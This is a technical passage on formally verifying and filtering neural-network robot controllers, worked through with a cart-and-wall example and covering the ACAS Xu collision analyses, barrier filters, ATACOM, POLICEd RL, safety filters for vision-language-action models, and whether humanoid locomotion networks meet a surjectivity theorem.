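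Running a network in reverse isn't practical, so the calculation has two stages. The first finds every state from which some permitted action would lead to the dangerous region. The second bounds the network's output over those states and discards any state from which no action within the bounds would lead to that region.

Suppose the cart is moving at 4 m/s, with the same steps of a tenth of a second. At full acceleration it would cover 0.415 metres in one step, so the first stage collects all distances up to 0.415. At these distances the policy commands almost exactly −3, and braking that hard, the cart covers only 0.385 metres. The second stage therefore discards the distances between 0.385 and 0.415.

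To go back another step, we treat the remaining states as the new dangerous region. As in the forward direction, looseness accumulates, because a set that is too large at one step loosens the network's bounds over it, which lets extra states into every earlier set. Splitting the candidate states at the current step tightens the bounds there but doesn't tighten those already computed for the steps nearer the collision. Rober and colleagues therefore also split the dangerous region and trace each piece back separately, which keeps all the sets small. For the same computing time, using both kinds of split reduced the error almost tenfold compared with using either alone.

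### Certificates that cover all future time

The step-by-step methods usually cover only as many steps as one computes. A certificate can cover all of them at once. It is a function V of the state that satisfies two conditions, which Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, state as follows:

- Every state with V ≤ 0 is safe.
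- If V ≤ 0 in the current state, then V ≤ 0 in the next state.

A robot that starts with V ≤ 0 therefore stays in safe states forever. Engineers call such a function a barrier certificate because the robot can't cross the boundary where V = 0. Any function that meets the conditions works, regardless of how it was found.

Hamilton-Jacobi analysis computes a function of this kind, V, defined as the worst violation of the safety requirement that would occur from the robot's current state under the best possible control. For the cart, the best control is full braking, which stops it d − v²/6 metres from the wall, so V = v²/6 − d. V is negative in exactly the states from which some controller could stop the cart before the wall. A given policy may not stop it from those states, so verifying the policy requires a function whose second condition holds under that policy.

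For most robots there is no such simple formula. The standard method solves an equation on a grid of states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to approximate V. Training doesn't guarantee that the network meets the two conditions, so a verifier has to check it.

Clement and colleagues train certificates for a fixed controller, using networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. An earlier method searched for individual states that violated the certificate's conditions and trained the network to correct them. The new method estimates whole regions of violations and draws training examples from across each region, so training is less likely to correct one state while leaving nearby states in violation. The final network must then pass a check by an exact solver.

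For a simulated three-joint arm that must not touch a wall, the new certificates covered about 70% of the states from which the controller was safe, as estimated by running it for 100 steps. The earlier method covered 49%. For a cart balancing a pole, both methods covered only about 45%, so a valid certificate can leave out more than half of the safe states.

### Why the cart never reaches the wall

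The policy a = 3 tanh(d − 2v) is simple enough for a proof by hand. The cart starts at rest 10 metres from the wall. Its distance d falls at the rate v, and its speed v rises at the rate a. The cart never backs away from the wall, so v is never negative.

1. The quantity d + v²/6 never rises. Its rate of change is −v + va/3, which equals −v(1 − tanh(d − 2v)), and tanh is always less than 1. Since the quantity starts at 10, it never exceeds 10.
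2. The speed stays below 3.8 m/s. The cart speeds up only while d is greater than 2v. At such times step 1 gives 2v + v²/6 < 10, which means that v is less than √96 − 6, or about 3.798.
3. The quantity d − 2v never falls below −0.75. Its rate of change is −v − 6 tanh(d − 2v). If it ever got down to −0.75, the second term would contribute +3.81, which is more than v can take away, so the quantity would be rising.
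4. When the cart comes within 2.9 metres of the wall, its speed in metres per second is less than its distance in metres. By step 3, 2v is at most 2.9 + 0.75, so v is at most 1.83.
5. From then on, v never exceeds d. Here V = v − d serves as the certificate. If v ever equalled d, the command would be −3 tanh d, and V would be changing at the rate d − 3 tanh d. This is negative for every d from just above 0 up to 2.9, so V would be falling and could not become positive.
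6. The distance therefore shrinks at a rate of at most d. Even at that rate, t seconds after passing the 2.9-metre mark the cart would still be 2.9e⁻ᵗ metres from the wall, which is never zero.

The cart creeps towards the wall for ever without touching it. At the start, 10 metres from the wall, the policy commands almost the full 3 m/s², so the proof doesn't rely on the policy being unable to accelerate hard.

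### An aircraft system that fails in closed loop

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second it advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Researchers compressed an early version of its very large rule table about a thousandfold into 45 small neural networks. The networks take as input the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading and both aircraft's speeds. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs.

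These networks became a standard test for verification tools, most of which check one network's outputs over a set of inputs. A typical property is that the network commands a turn whenever the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the system as a whole prevents collisions. They assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow each advisory exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed. They defined a collision as coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. Each encounter began with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, the distance at which the system switches on.

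The method works backwards from collisions. It first rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the networks see them, so that each network acts like a lookup table. With a coarse grid, the possible collisions fall into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, the program calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, runs the networks on every rounded state there, and keeps the states in which the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the collision. It repeats this until no states remain or until it reaches one beyond 60,760 feet, which completes a path from a permitted start to a collision.

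The program usually found such a path in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks and no rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. In another, the intruder approached from behind, and the aircraft was already leaving the intruder's path when the system turned it back. The property about an intruder directly ahead does not rule this out.

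Many of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. When Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft using the system to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the program proved the system safe after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The proof applies to the system with rounding, so an aircraft would have to use that version to benefit from it. They found another collision using the original networks at 964.1 feet per second, just below this range.

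Restricting the intruder to low speeds didn't prevent collisions. In one encounter, with the intruder flying at 390.1 feet per second, the aircraft collided after 159 seconds. In the last few seconds, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles describe the same direction but are far apart as network inputs, and Bak and Tran suspect that the jump caused the collision.

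Earlier simulations with sensor noise had estimated the probability of a near-collision at about one in 10,000, but had not shown whether the noise or the system was the cause. Bak and Tran tried random testing under their own ideal conditions, simulating 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters. A batch contained 17 collisions on average when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude and 0.07 when their altitudes were converging. In the simulated same-altitude collisions, the system's own aircraft never flew faster than 452.3 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 881.6. Manganaris and colleagues call a search for violations falsification and distinguish it from verification, because failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists. Evans and Armellin reject random testing as a proof of safety for spacecraft controllers because it leaves the states between samples untested.

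### What the guarantee depends on

Proofs of this kind hold only for the starting states, physics and sensor errors they assume. The cart's proof covers a start at rest 10 metres from the wall. If the cart starts at rest 60 metres away, it accelerates to about 13.8 m/s with 27.6 metres left. Stopping from that speed takes almost 32 metres even at full braking, so the cart crashes.

The physics matters just as much. Suppose the cart starts 10 metres away, as in the proof, but its worn brakes can slow it by only 0.5 m/s². It reaches about 3.6 m/s with 7.3 metres left, but needs about 13 metres to stop. For real robots, the model of the physics is often an approximation. Akintunde and colleagues train a second network to imitate the pendulum's motion and point out that its errors matter more as the number of steps grows. For their guarantee, Clement and colleagues likewise assume that a learned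 model of the robot under its controller is exact throughout the certified region, and they suggest adding a safety margin to allow for its errors.

Their tests with a one-tenth-scale racing car show that a guarantee proved for a simplified model may not hold in more realistic conditions. They proved a certificate for a simple backup controller, using a model in which the width of the corridor never changes. When this controller drove alone in a more realistic simulation, with obstacles, disturbances and a steering delay of 0.11 seconds, it crashed in four of five runs. The simulation did not meet the proof's assumptions, so the crashes don't contradict it. The certificate was still useful. The main controller crashed in all five runs when it drove alone, but the car completed all five without a collision when they used the certificate to decide when the backup should take over.

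The proof for the cart also assumes that its sensor is accurate. If the sensor reads one metre too high, the policy steers the cart towards the point where the sensor reads zero, which is one metre beyond the wall. Everett and colleagues can allow for errors in sensing and motion, as long as each error stays within known limits. An attacker who controls the sensor, or who plays a video clip to the robot's camera as Jiang and Haghtalab imagine, can exceed those limits, so a proof that assumes them does not protect against such an attacker.

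## The view that a controller should be able to produce all the safe actions and no others

Closed-loop proofs determine where an unmodified policy network can lead the robot. Another approach is to control what reaches the motors, either by correcting the network's output or by designing the network to output only safe actions. A network built of Pre-LayerNorm blocks can still produce any output however it is trained, but that matters less if unsafe outputs are corrected before they reach the motors.

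On this view, the motors should receive only actions from the safe action set, and every action in that set should stay available. The set contains the actions that, taken in the current state, leave the robot able to stay safe.

### What goes wrong when a safe action is missing

Suppose an engineer limits the cart's braking to 1 m/s² so that its load won't tip over. Every command is now gentle, but stopping from 4 m/s takes 4²/2 = 8 metres instead of about 2.7. A cart moving at that speed 5 metres from the wall could have stopped under the old limit, but now it will crash. Similarly, a car that can make only gentle turns can't swerve around a child.

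A policy network sends only one command in each state, so "available" here describes the last stage of the controller, which turns the network's raw output into a motor command. In each state, each safe action should be reachable from some raw output. Training then determines which of these actions the robot takes.

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), due to apply from January 2027, includes a safety requirement in Annex III that the control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. This rule excludes actions outside those limits but does not require the system to be able to produce all the safe actions within them.

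### Correcting the command after the network

The simplest correction is a fixed limit on the network's output. Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) point out in *POLICEd RL* that a final tanh is enough to impose one, and the cart's policy already has a final tanh. But a fixed limit is the same in every state, so it must either allow full acceleration next to the wall or forbid it everywhere.

*Learning to Generate All Feasible Actions* (Theile, Bernardini and colleagues, 2024) compares three corrections that do depend on the state. All three need a feasibility model, a program that tests whether an action is safe in a given state.

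- Rejection replaces an unsafe proposal with a backup action, such as full braking. It is simple and its timing is predictable, but the backup usually takes no account of the task.
- Resampling works for random policies. It draws another proposal and tests that one, falling back on the backup action if time runs out. If the policy's distribution is narrow and lies mostly outside the safe set, this may take many draws.
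- Projection replaces an unsafe proposal with the closest safe action. The closest action isn't always the best one for the task, and finding it may require solving an optimisation problem at every step.

When the safe actions form a single interval, projection is the same as clipping, which moves any value outside the interval to the nearest endpoint.

A robot with only a few possible actions can use a shield, which removes the unsafe ones before the policy chooses. Engineers can write a shield's rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must always stay out of a busy conference room and eventually visit the break room.

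A shield has to check beyond the next step. In one version of the cart example, the cart moves along a row of squares towards a wall. In each step its speed changes by −1, 0 or 1, and then it moves that many squares. It crashes if its distance to the wall falls to 0 or below. If the cart is 4 squares away with a speed of 2, speeding up leaves it 1 square away with a speed of 3. It hasn't crashed yet, but even if it brakes on the next step, it moves 2 squares and hits the wall. If it keeps its speed instead, it ends up 2 squares away and can still stop. The shield therefore removes speeding up and keeps the other two actions. Because it can check every action in every state, it can leave exactly the safe ones.

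### A barrier filter on the cart

The ordinary cart has a continuous range of accelerations, so a program can't test them one at a time. The filter can instead use a control barrier function, a formula h of the state that is zero or more when the state is safe. The filter allows only actions that keep h from falling too fast as h approaches zero.

For the cart, let h be the distance that would be left after a stop at full braking, so h = d − v²/6. This is the Hamilton-Jacobi function from the discussion of certificates with its sign reversed. We require

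dh/dt ≥ −h.

As h shrinks, this rule slows its fall. If h is 5 at the start, it is at least 5e⁻ᵗ after t seconds, so it never reaches zero. Since d falls at the rate v, and v rises at the rate a, the rule becomes

−v − va/3 ≥ −h, or a ≤ 3h/v − 3

for a cart moving towards the wall. The table gives the limit in four states.

| Distance d (m) | Speed v (m/s) | Margin h (m) | Limit on a (m/s²) | Allowed actions |
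| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 2 | 5.33 | 5 | −3 to 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.33 | −1 | −3 to −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.50 | −2.5 | −3 to −2.5 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −3 only |

At 6 metres the limit is higher than the motors can reach, so the filter changes nothing. In the last state the filter allows only full braking. The limit never drops below −3 while h is zero or more, so a cart that starts with a positive margin always has an allowed action.

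The filter requires no information about the network. At d = 2, v = 2, the reversed policy, a = 3 tanh(2v − d), outputs an acceleration of about 2.89, and the filter changes it to −1. Under the original policy, the cart crashed when it started at rest 60 metres from the wall. With the filter, the cart accelerates to about 10.7 m/s with 40.7 metres left. The filter then starts to reduce the cart's acceleration, and the cart never hits the wall.

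The rule is more cautious than necessary. At d = 2, v = 2, the cart could coast for a moment and still stop in time, but the filter makes it brake. Requiring only dh/dt ≥ −5h would raise the limit there from −1 to 7, which in practice removes the limit. The cart would then brake later and harder, leaving less room for errors in the model. The set of "all the safe actions" therefore depends partly on how much margin the engineer wants. For the rest of the example, we take the table's allowed actions as the safe set.

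### Covering the safe set

When d = 2 and v = 2, the safe set runs from −3 to −1. If the network can propose any action from −3 to 3, clipping keeps every safe action available, because it leaves safe proposals unchanged. But it turns every proposal from −1 to 3, two-thirds of the range, into −1.

Alternatively, the network can output a number u from −1 to 1, which the controller rescales:

a = −2 + u.

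This function is surjective onto the safe set, and each safe action comes from exactly one u. For other states, let L be the smaller of 3 and the filter's limit. The formula is then a = −3 + (L + 3)(u + 1)/2, which gives the full range of accelerations when the filter's limit is at least 3.

The difference between clipping and rescaling matters for learning because many training methods work out how a small change in the network's output would affect the result. Changing a proposal from 1 to 1.1 has no effect under clipping, because both become −1, whereas under rescaling every change in u changes the acceleration. Theile and colleagues raise a related problem with projection, which moves all the unsafe proposals onto the edges of the safe set, so algorithms that use the probability density of actions have to be modified. They also argue that rejection, resampling and projection make the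 robot safe without helping it learn the task. Unless the algorithm ignores its unsafe proposals, it still has to make many of them to learn which to avoid.

Unlike clipping, rescaling also changes outputs that were already safe. If a finished network outputs −1 at d = 2, v = 2, this becomes u = −1/3 on the new scale, so the cart would brake at 2.33 m/s². Rescaling therefore suits a network that is trained with it in place.

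Even then, the safe set has to stay the same during training. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers robots that learn the constraint while they learn the task. Each time the constraint changes, the same network output leads to a different action, which can make training fail.

#### Learning the whole set

An interval is easy to cover. Ehrlich, Arad and colleagues (2026), in *Surjective Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks*, have a construction for larger outputs, which they use for reconstructing images. They split the input into two parts, x₀ and x₁, and compute

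y = x₀ · s(x₁) + t(x₁),

where s and t are networks and s is always positive. For any target y and any x₁, the choice x₀ = (y − t(x₁))/s(x₁) produces y. The block is therefore surjective for all weights. Applied to the cart, a tanh and the rescaling formula would turn y into any acceleration strictly between −3 and L.

The set of safe actions for a real robot can have an irregular shape with no known formula. Theile and colleagues train a network, called the "feasibility policy", to cover this set. It takes in the state and a point z from a simple space, such as a square, and outputs an action. As z ranges over that space, the outputs should range over all the safe actions. A second network, the objective policy, then learns which z is best for the task.

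The feasibility policy is trained to spread its actions evenly over the safe set and produce none outside it. The algorithm gives the policy random values of z, estimates the density of the resulting actions, and tests points near them with the feasibility model. It then adjusts the network so that actions move towards safe regions where there are too few and away from places where there are too many. Training needs only the feasibility model, so the robot itself doesn't have to try unsafe actions.

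In one test the action was a curved path for a robot among obstacles. A path was feasible if it avoided the obstacles, had a length within given limits and didn't bend too sharply. On a randomly generated map, 254 of the network's 256 paths were feasible. On a map with four separate groups of feasible paths, the network produced paths in all four but also produced more infeasible paths.

Such errors occur because a continuous function maps a connected set, such as a square, to a connected set. Suppose a robot can pass a post on the left or the right but can't go straight on. Its safe steering angles form two separate intervals. If a continuous network can output angles in both intervals, then some z gives an angle between them, which steers the robot into the post. When the safe set is in separate pieces, no continuous network of this kind can produce all the safe actions and no others. A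 final check can reject the unsafe actions. Theile and colleagues test a version that discards the proposals its second network rates as least likely to succeed.

They also trained networks to grasp objects in simulation. An H-shaped object had five separate groups of good grasps, and the best versions of their method found all five. They compared it with a method close to Soft Actor-Critic, a standard learning algorithm that rewards variety. Nearly all of that method's grasps came from one group, so a network can learn to act safely without learning all the safe actions.

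The grasping tests don't show whether coverage speeds up learning of a further task. A follow-up, *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024), addresses this question. If the feasibility policy were perfect, the objective policy could choose any z without violating the constraints, so it wouldn't have to learn them. The paper argues that this can greatly improve training, mainly because there is less to explore.

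### ATACOM

The ATACOM method ("Acting on the TAngent space of the COnstraint Manifold") derives a safe action space directly from the robot's physics. It is meant to let a robot use reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) on real hardware, where even early mistakes have to be harmless. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) gives its theory.

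On the cart it works as follows. The safety condition is v²/6 − d ≤ 0. We add a "slack" μ that makes up the difference:

v²/6 − d + μ = 0.

Here μ equals the margin h, and the cart is safe as long as this equation holds with μ at zero or more. Let μ change at the rate μw, where w is an extra command that acts only inside the computer. If w is bounded, μ changes more and more slowly as it nears zero and never gets there. For the equation to keep holding, its left-hand side must not change, which means

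v + va/3 + μw = 0.

This is one equation in two unknowns, a and w, so its solutions form a line. ATACOM starts from the solution with the smallest values and lets the network choose how far to move along the line. At d = 2 and v = 2, this gives a ≈ −0.6 + 0.89u, where u is the network's output. When μ = 0, the equation reduces to a = −3, so the cart brakes at full force whatever the network outputs.

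ATACOM doesn't automatically keep every safe action available. If u is between −1 and 1, the cart's acceleration at d = 2, v = 2 is between about −1.5 and 0.3, so the cart can't brake at full force, although that would be safe. Widening the range of u to between −3 and 3 restores full braking but also allows accelerations up to about 2.1, so the cart may brake later.

The full controller also has a term that pulls the robot back to the surface defined by the equation if errors carry it off. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues prove that a robot that starts on the surface stays on it, and one that starts close enough approaches it over time. The theorem assumes a known model of the robot in which the control input enters linearly. The constraints must be differentiable, some safe state must exist, and the number of constraints at their limit must never exceed the number of control inputs. The cart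 has one input, so it could handle a wall in front but not a wall in front and a truck close behind. The motors must also be strong enough to carry out the solution. The paper also shows that bounded disturbances cause only bounded violations.

The researchers tested ATACOM on air hockey, in which a robot arm must strike a puck quickly without hitting the table. AIhub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), a summary by the developers, describes simulations of a flat arm with limits on its joint speeds and a Kuka industrial arm that had to keep its end on the plane of the table and the rest of the arm clear. Both learned good policies quickly with few violations. The violations could not be eliminated because the theory assumes continuous control and a digital controller acts in steps, but shorter steps made them smaller. In the 2024 paper, a real robot continued to learn while playing,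 whereas earlier real robots had only run policies trained beforehand.

### POLICEd RL

Bouvier and colleagues build the restriction into the policy network, so no filter has to run afterwards. Their method, POLICEd RL, keeps a robot from crossing a flat boundary in its state space, such as a maximum speed. They mark out a buffer in front of the boundary and train the policy to push the robot back everywhere inside it.

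It is hard to verify that the policy pushes back everywhere in the buffer, because the buffer contains infinitely many states. Networks built from ReLU-like functions are piecewise linear, and an earlier algorithm called POLICE adjusts a network's biases so that a chosen region, here the buffer, lies within a single linear piece. Each state in the buffer is a weighted average of the corners, so the policy's action there is the same weighted average of its actions at the corners. If the robot's physics is also linear, checking that the policy pushes back at each corner is enough to show that it does so throughout the buffer.

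Real physics is only roughly linear. Let ε be the largest error that a linear model makes in the speed at which the robot approaches the boundary. The theorem requires the robot to retreat from the boundary at a speed of at least 2ε at every corner. One ε covers the model's error at the corners, and the other covers its error inside the buffer. The robot then never moves towards the boundary while it is in the buffer. If the controller acts in steps, the buffer must also be too wide for the robot to cross in one step.

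POLICEd RL requires the action to affect the constrained quantity directly. It could enforce a speed limit on the cart, because the motor acts directly on the speed. It can't guarantee that the cart stays off the wall, because the motor affects the distance only through the speed.

Bouvier and colleagues tested the method on a pole balanced on a simulated cart. In the buffer, where the pole leaned between 0.1 and 0.2 radians to one side, it was not allowed to fall further that way. After 1,180 training episodes, the POLICEd network pushed back at every corner of the buffer. An ordinary network trained with the same penalties balanced the pole equally well but never met the condition across the whole buffer.

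In a harder test, a simulated arm with seven joints had to reach a target without crossing a forbidden surface. Each trained policy ran for 500 episodes.

| Method | Reached the target with no violation | Episodes with no violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| POLICEd RL | 93.4% | 100% |
| PPO-Barrier, which learns a safety certificate | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| TD3, with penalties for violations | 12.0% | 28.4% |
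| CPO, which limits expected violations | 2.0% | 89.9% |
| POLICEd RL without penalties | 41.6% | 41.6% |

The paper claims a 40% margin over the alternatives in safe completion, but in its own results PPO-Barrier is only 7 points behind. The last row also shows that a network that is linear in the buffer isn't necessarily safe, because it may push the wrong way. The linear design makes the safety condition easy to check but doesn't guarantee that training will satisfy it.

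The guarantee also fails if the estimate of ε, which comes from sampled movements, is too low. The number of corners in a box-shaped buffer also doubles with each additional state variable. A buffer over the arm's ten variables has 1,024 corners, and one over the 128 pixels of the taxiing aircraft's shrunken camera image would have about 3 × 10³⁸.

### Filters on vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a large network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. Researchers have mostly added filters to these models after training, because retraining is expensive and a filter can use a few geometric quantities instead of all the pixels.

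Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a filter of this kind, called AEGIS, in *VLSA*. A separate vision-language model uses the instruction and a view of the scene to identify the obstacle most likely to get in the way. This step matters because a filter that treated every object as an obstacle would stop the robot from grasping anything. Other software locates the obstacle with depth cameras and encloses it in an ellipsoid. A second ellipsoid encloses the robot's gripper. The barrier function h is the distance between the two ellipsoids, and the filter picks the action closest to the robot policy's proposal that satisfies the barrier rule.

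AEGIS was tested on SafeLIBERO, a set of 1,600 simulated episodes with obstacles near the target or in the robot's path. The reported improvement was more than 50% in the rate of avoiding obstacles and nearly 10% in task success. A filter can improve task success because a collision may ruin the task.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) applies the constraints while the model is generating its action. The paper gives results for each SafeLIBERO task. The following figures are averages over the eight scenarios in the benchmark's "Object" group.

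| Controller | Episodes without collision | Tasks completed | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5, a vision-language-action model, alone | 23% | 54% | 223 |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | 75% | 80% | 201 |
| Constrained flow matching | 84% | 86% | 306 |

Results in individual scenarios differ widely from the averages. In one scenario AEGIS completed the task in 92% of episodes but avoided collisions in only 32%. A theorem guarantees that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, provided AEGIS has picked the right obstacle and both ellipsoids fully enclose their objects. The theorem does not cover the rest of the arm or a second obstacle. Newer filters, such as those in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) and *VLPSA* (2026), protect more of the robot's body.

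Giving the filter perfect information separates perception errors from other failures. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter that looks ahead with an exact simulator. It raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark. In one combination the share rose from 65.7% to 91.4%, so even an exact model didn't make every episode safe. The filter sometimes interfered with the task, and the largest change in task success was a fall from 88% to 83%.

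Other filters have blocked the task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robot had to lift a bag without spilling its contents. One filter, trained on camera data, prevented the spill but also stopped the robot from lifting the bag. The paper attributes this partly to training the filter on yes-or-no labels for failure. Such a filter can't rank two actions by safety until failure is close, so it intervenes late and abruptly.

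A filter can also leave all the safe actions available to a policy that hasn't learned how to use them. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens after an intervention. A model that learns from human demonstrations is trained mostly on the usual path to the target. When the filter steers the arm around an obstacle, the arm ends up in positions that the demonstrations never covered, and the model's next proposals are unreliable.

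Their remedy is to vary the demonstrations without collecting more of them. In one scheme, people guided the robot along paths that were curved or shifted left or right, with no obstacle present. In another, they showed it ways over and around both sides of an obstacle blocking the usual path. On a real robot arm with a safety filter, the varied demonstrations raised the rate of completing the task safely from 0% to as much as 90%. The theory behind the method is that adding demonstrations helps coverage if they resemble the filtered robot's states more closely than the usual ones do. The designer can't check this in advance, because those states depend on the policy, the filter and the surroundings.

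### When the filter is wrong or has no safe action left

With a filter, the safety proof depends on the filter's information instead of the network, so it requires accurate sensors and physics, as closed-loop proofs do. If the cart's sensor reads half a metre too high at d = 2, v = 2, the filter allows accelerations up to −0.25 instead of −1. If the network keeps outputting positive accelerations, the cart then hits the wall. An attacker who falsifies the readings can cause the same crash.

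Engineers can restore the guarantee by subtracting the largest expected error from every reading. But if the sensor may be wrong by half a metre in either direction, the cart may then have to stay as much as a metre from the wall, so the filter blocks some safe actions as well as the unsafe ones. Worn brakes are also a danger, because the filter relies on the cart being able to brake at 3 m/s².

A controller that acts in steps can cause a collision even with perfect information. When the cart is at rest 1 centimetre from the wall, the barrier rule allows any acceleration, because h is positive and the cart isn't moving. If the controller updates every tenth of a second, an acceleration of 3 m/s² towards the wall would carry the cart 1.5 centimetres before the next update, so it hits the wall. A filter for a digital controller therefore has to check the state at the end of each step as well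 as at the start.

Sometimes no safe action exists. If someone places a box 1 metre in front of a cart moving at 3 m/s, the margin is −0.5 metres and following the rule would require more braking force than the motors can produce. The designer must decide in advance what the controller should do in such a case. For its real-world tests, *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) uses a barrier filter with a slack variable, which softens the constraint so that the filter can violate it when necessary. The filter then always returns an action, but that action may be unsafe. Braking as hard as possible is still the best choice for the cart, since it reduces the force of the impact.

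Other agents can also remove a robot's options gradually. According to its developers, ATACOM ensures safety at each step but not over the long term when the robot's surroundings work against it. They give the example of a prey animal that avoids every predator at each moment while the group closes in, until the prey has nowhere to go. To prevent this, the safe set would have to exclude any action that lets the predators complete the trap, which requires a model of what they can do.

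A harmful task can also consist entirely of permitted movements. A hospital robot may take the wrong medicine to a patient along a smooth path without touching anything, and a filter based on distances would not stop it. Designers can add rules about meaning as well as geometry. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites earlier work by Brunke and colleagues that enforces such "semantic" constraints with barrier functions. Temporal logic can also express a rule such as "never deliver a medicine before a nurse has checked the label". For such a rule to work, someone has to think of it, and the robot has to recognise the medicine, the nurse and the check.

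## Do the networks used on robots meet the theorem's conditions?

The surjectivity theorem is a warning about robots only if they run the kind of network it describes. It assumes that the input can be any vector in the embedding space, which contains the lists of numbers passed between blocks, and that the output is a vector of the same length. A robot's network also needs components that turn sensor readings into such vectors and turn the output into motor commands, and any of these components can limit which commands the robot can produce.

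### The humanoid policy, from sensor to motor

Jiang and Haghtalab take their robot example from *Real-World Humanoid Locomotion with Reinforcement Learning* (Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues, 2023). The policy in that paper controls Digit, a walking robot. It takes no camera input, so the attack Jiang and Haghtalab imagine, playing a video clip to the robot, would not affect it.

The policy works from measurements of the robot's own joints and movement. *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Radosavovic, Kamat and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor that uses the same transformer. The successor's inputs are the angle and speed of every joint, the body's velocity and rotation, the walking velocity that the operator wants, and the previous action. Digit has four joints in each arm and eleven measurable joints in each leg, 30 in all. Without the previous action, the observation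 therefore has 30 + 30 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 69 numbers.

In the original policy, an encoder, which is a small network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons, turns the readings from each time step into a vector of 192 numbers. Four transformer blocks process the vectors of the last 16 steps. An action head, another small network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons, then turns the newest vector into the action. The action's 32 numbers are target angles for 16 joints and two gains, stiffness and damping, for each of eight leg joints.

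A simple controller converts these numbers into torques:

torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle) − damping × joint speed.

In the successor, the network updates its action 50 times a second while this controller runs 2,000 times a second, so the same action produces different torques as the leg moves. A negative stiffness would drive the joint away from its target, which is why it matters whether the network can output one and whether the interface would accept it.

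The theorem covers only the four blocks in the middle, not the encoder, the action head or the joint controller. If the four blocks could receive any 192 numbers at each step, they could output any 192 numbers.

Two other differences don't affect whether the theorem applies. Jiang and Haghtalab give each past action its own place in the sequence, whereas the humanoid policy puts it in the same vector as the observation. The policy also drops everything older than 16 steps. The proof requires only that the past is already fixed when an attacker chooses the next observation, which is true in both cases.

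### What survives with a linear encoder and a linear head

A sister model is simpler at both ends. Radosavovic, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Humanoid Locomotion as Next Token Prediction*, use a single matrix as the encoder and another as the output layer, around a transformer of the same size. Call the encoder matrix E and the part of the output matrix that produces the action P. If o is the observation and T the transformer, then

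action = P T(Eo).

In their proof about chatbots, Jiang and Haghtalab show that a stack of Pre-LayerNorm blocks changes the vector at each position by at most a constant C, which depends on the weights but not on the input. We can therefore write T(Eo) as Eo + s, where the length of s never exceeds C. This gives

action = PEo + Ps.

The first term grows with the observation and the second is bounded. The next result follows from that bound, though the paper does not state it.

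Suppose first that the observation can take any value and that PE has full row rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others. Then PEo alone can equal any list of commands. To produce a target action y, we need an observation with PEo = y − Ps. The right-hand side stays within a fixed distance of y however o changes, so Brouwer's theorem gives a solution, as it did for one block, and every action is reachable. The previous action and the code for position in the sequence only add a constant, which shifts the target.

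If PE lacks full row rank, the network cannot produce every action. For example, if there are two motors and the rows of PE are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the second entry of PEo is always twice the first. The bounded term can move the action off that line, but only by a limited distance, so no observation produces most pairs of large commands. If there are at least as many observation numbers as commands, this exact dependence between rows is as rare as the equation ps = qr was for a single layer.

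More importantly, real sensor readings are bounded. If B is the greatest length of the observation vector, and ‖P‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix P can stretch a vector, then no action can be longer than ‖PE‖B + ‖P‖C.

The fixed-point argument also gives a guarantee in the other direction. If an observation of length 1/σ is enough to move PEo by one unit in any direction, then every action of length up to σB − ‖P‖C is reachable from observations within the limit. If this bound is negative, the argument guarantees nothing.

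Take the block x − 4n(x) from the discussion of the theorem, with an encoder that doubles the sensor reading and a head that halves the result. The action is

a = o − 2n(2o).

Here PE = 1, σ = 1 and ‖P‖C = ½ × 4 = 2. The weights stay the same in the following three cases, and only the sensor's range changes. With an unlimited sensor, a reading of about 12 produces the action 10. If the sensor reports only values from −5 to 5, the formulas guarantee every action from −3 to 3 and exclude everything beyond ±7. The true range is −3.01 to 3.01. If the sensor reports only values from −1 to 1, the formulas no longer guarantee any action, and the true range is about −0.94 to 0.94.

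The sister model also rescales its inputs with BatchNorm, which normalises them using averages over many training examples. After training, BatchNorm applies a fixed scale and shift to each reading, so it does not bound the input.

#### Small networks at both ends

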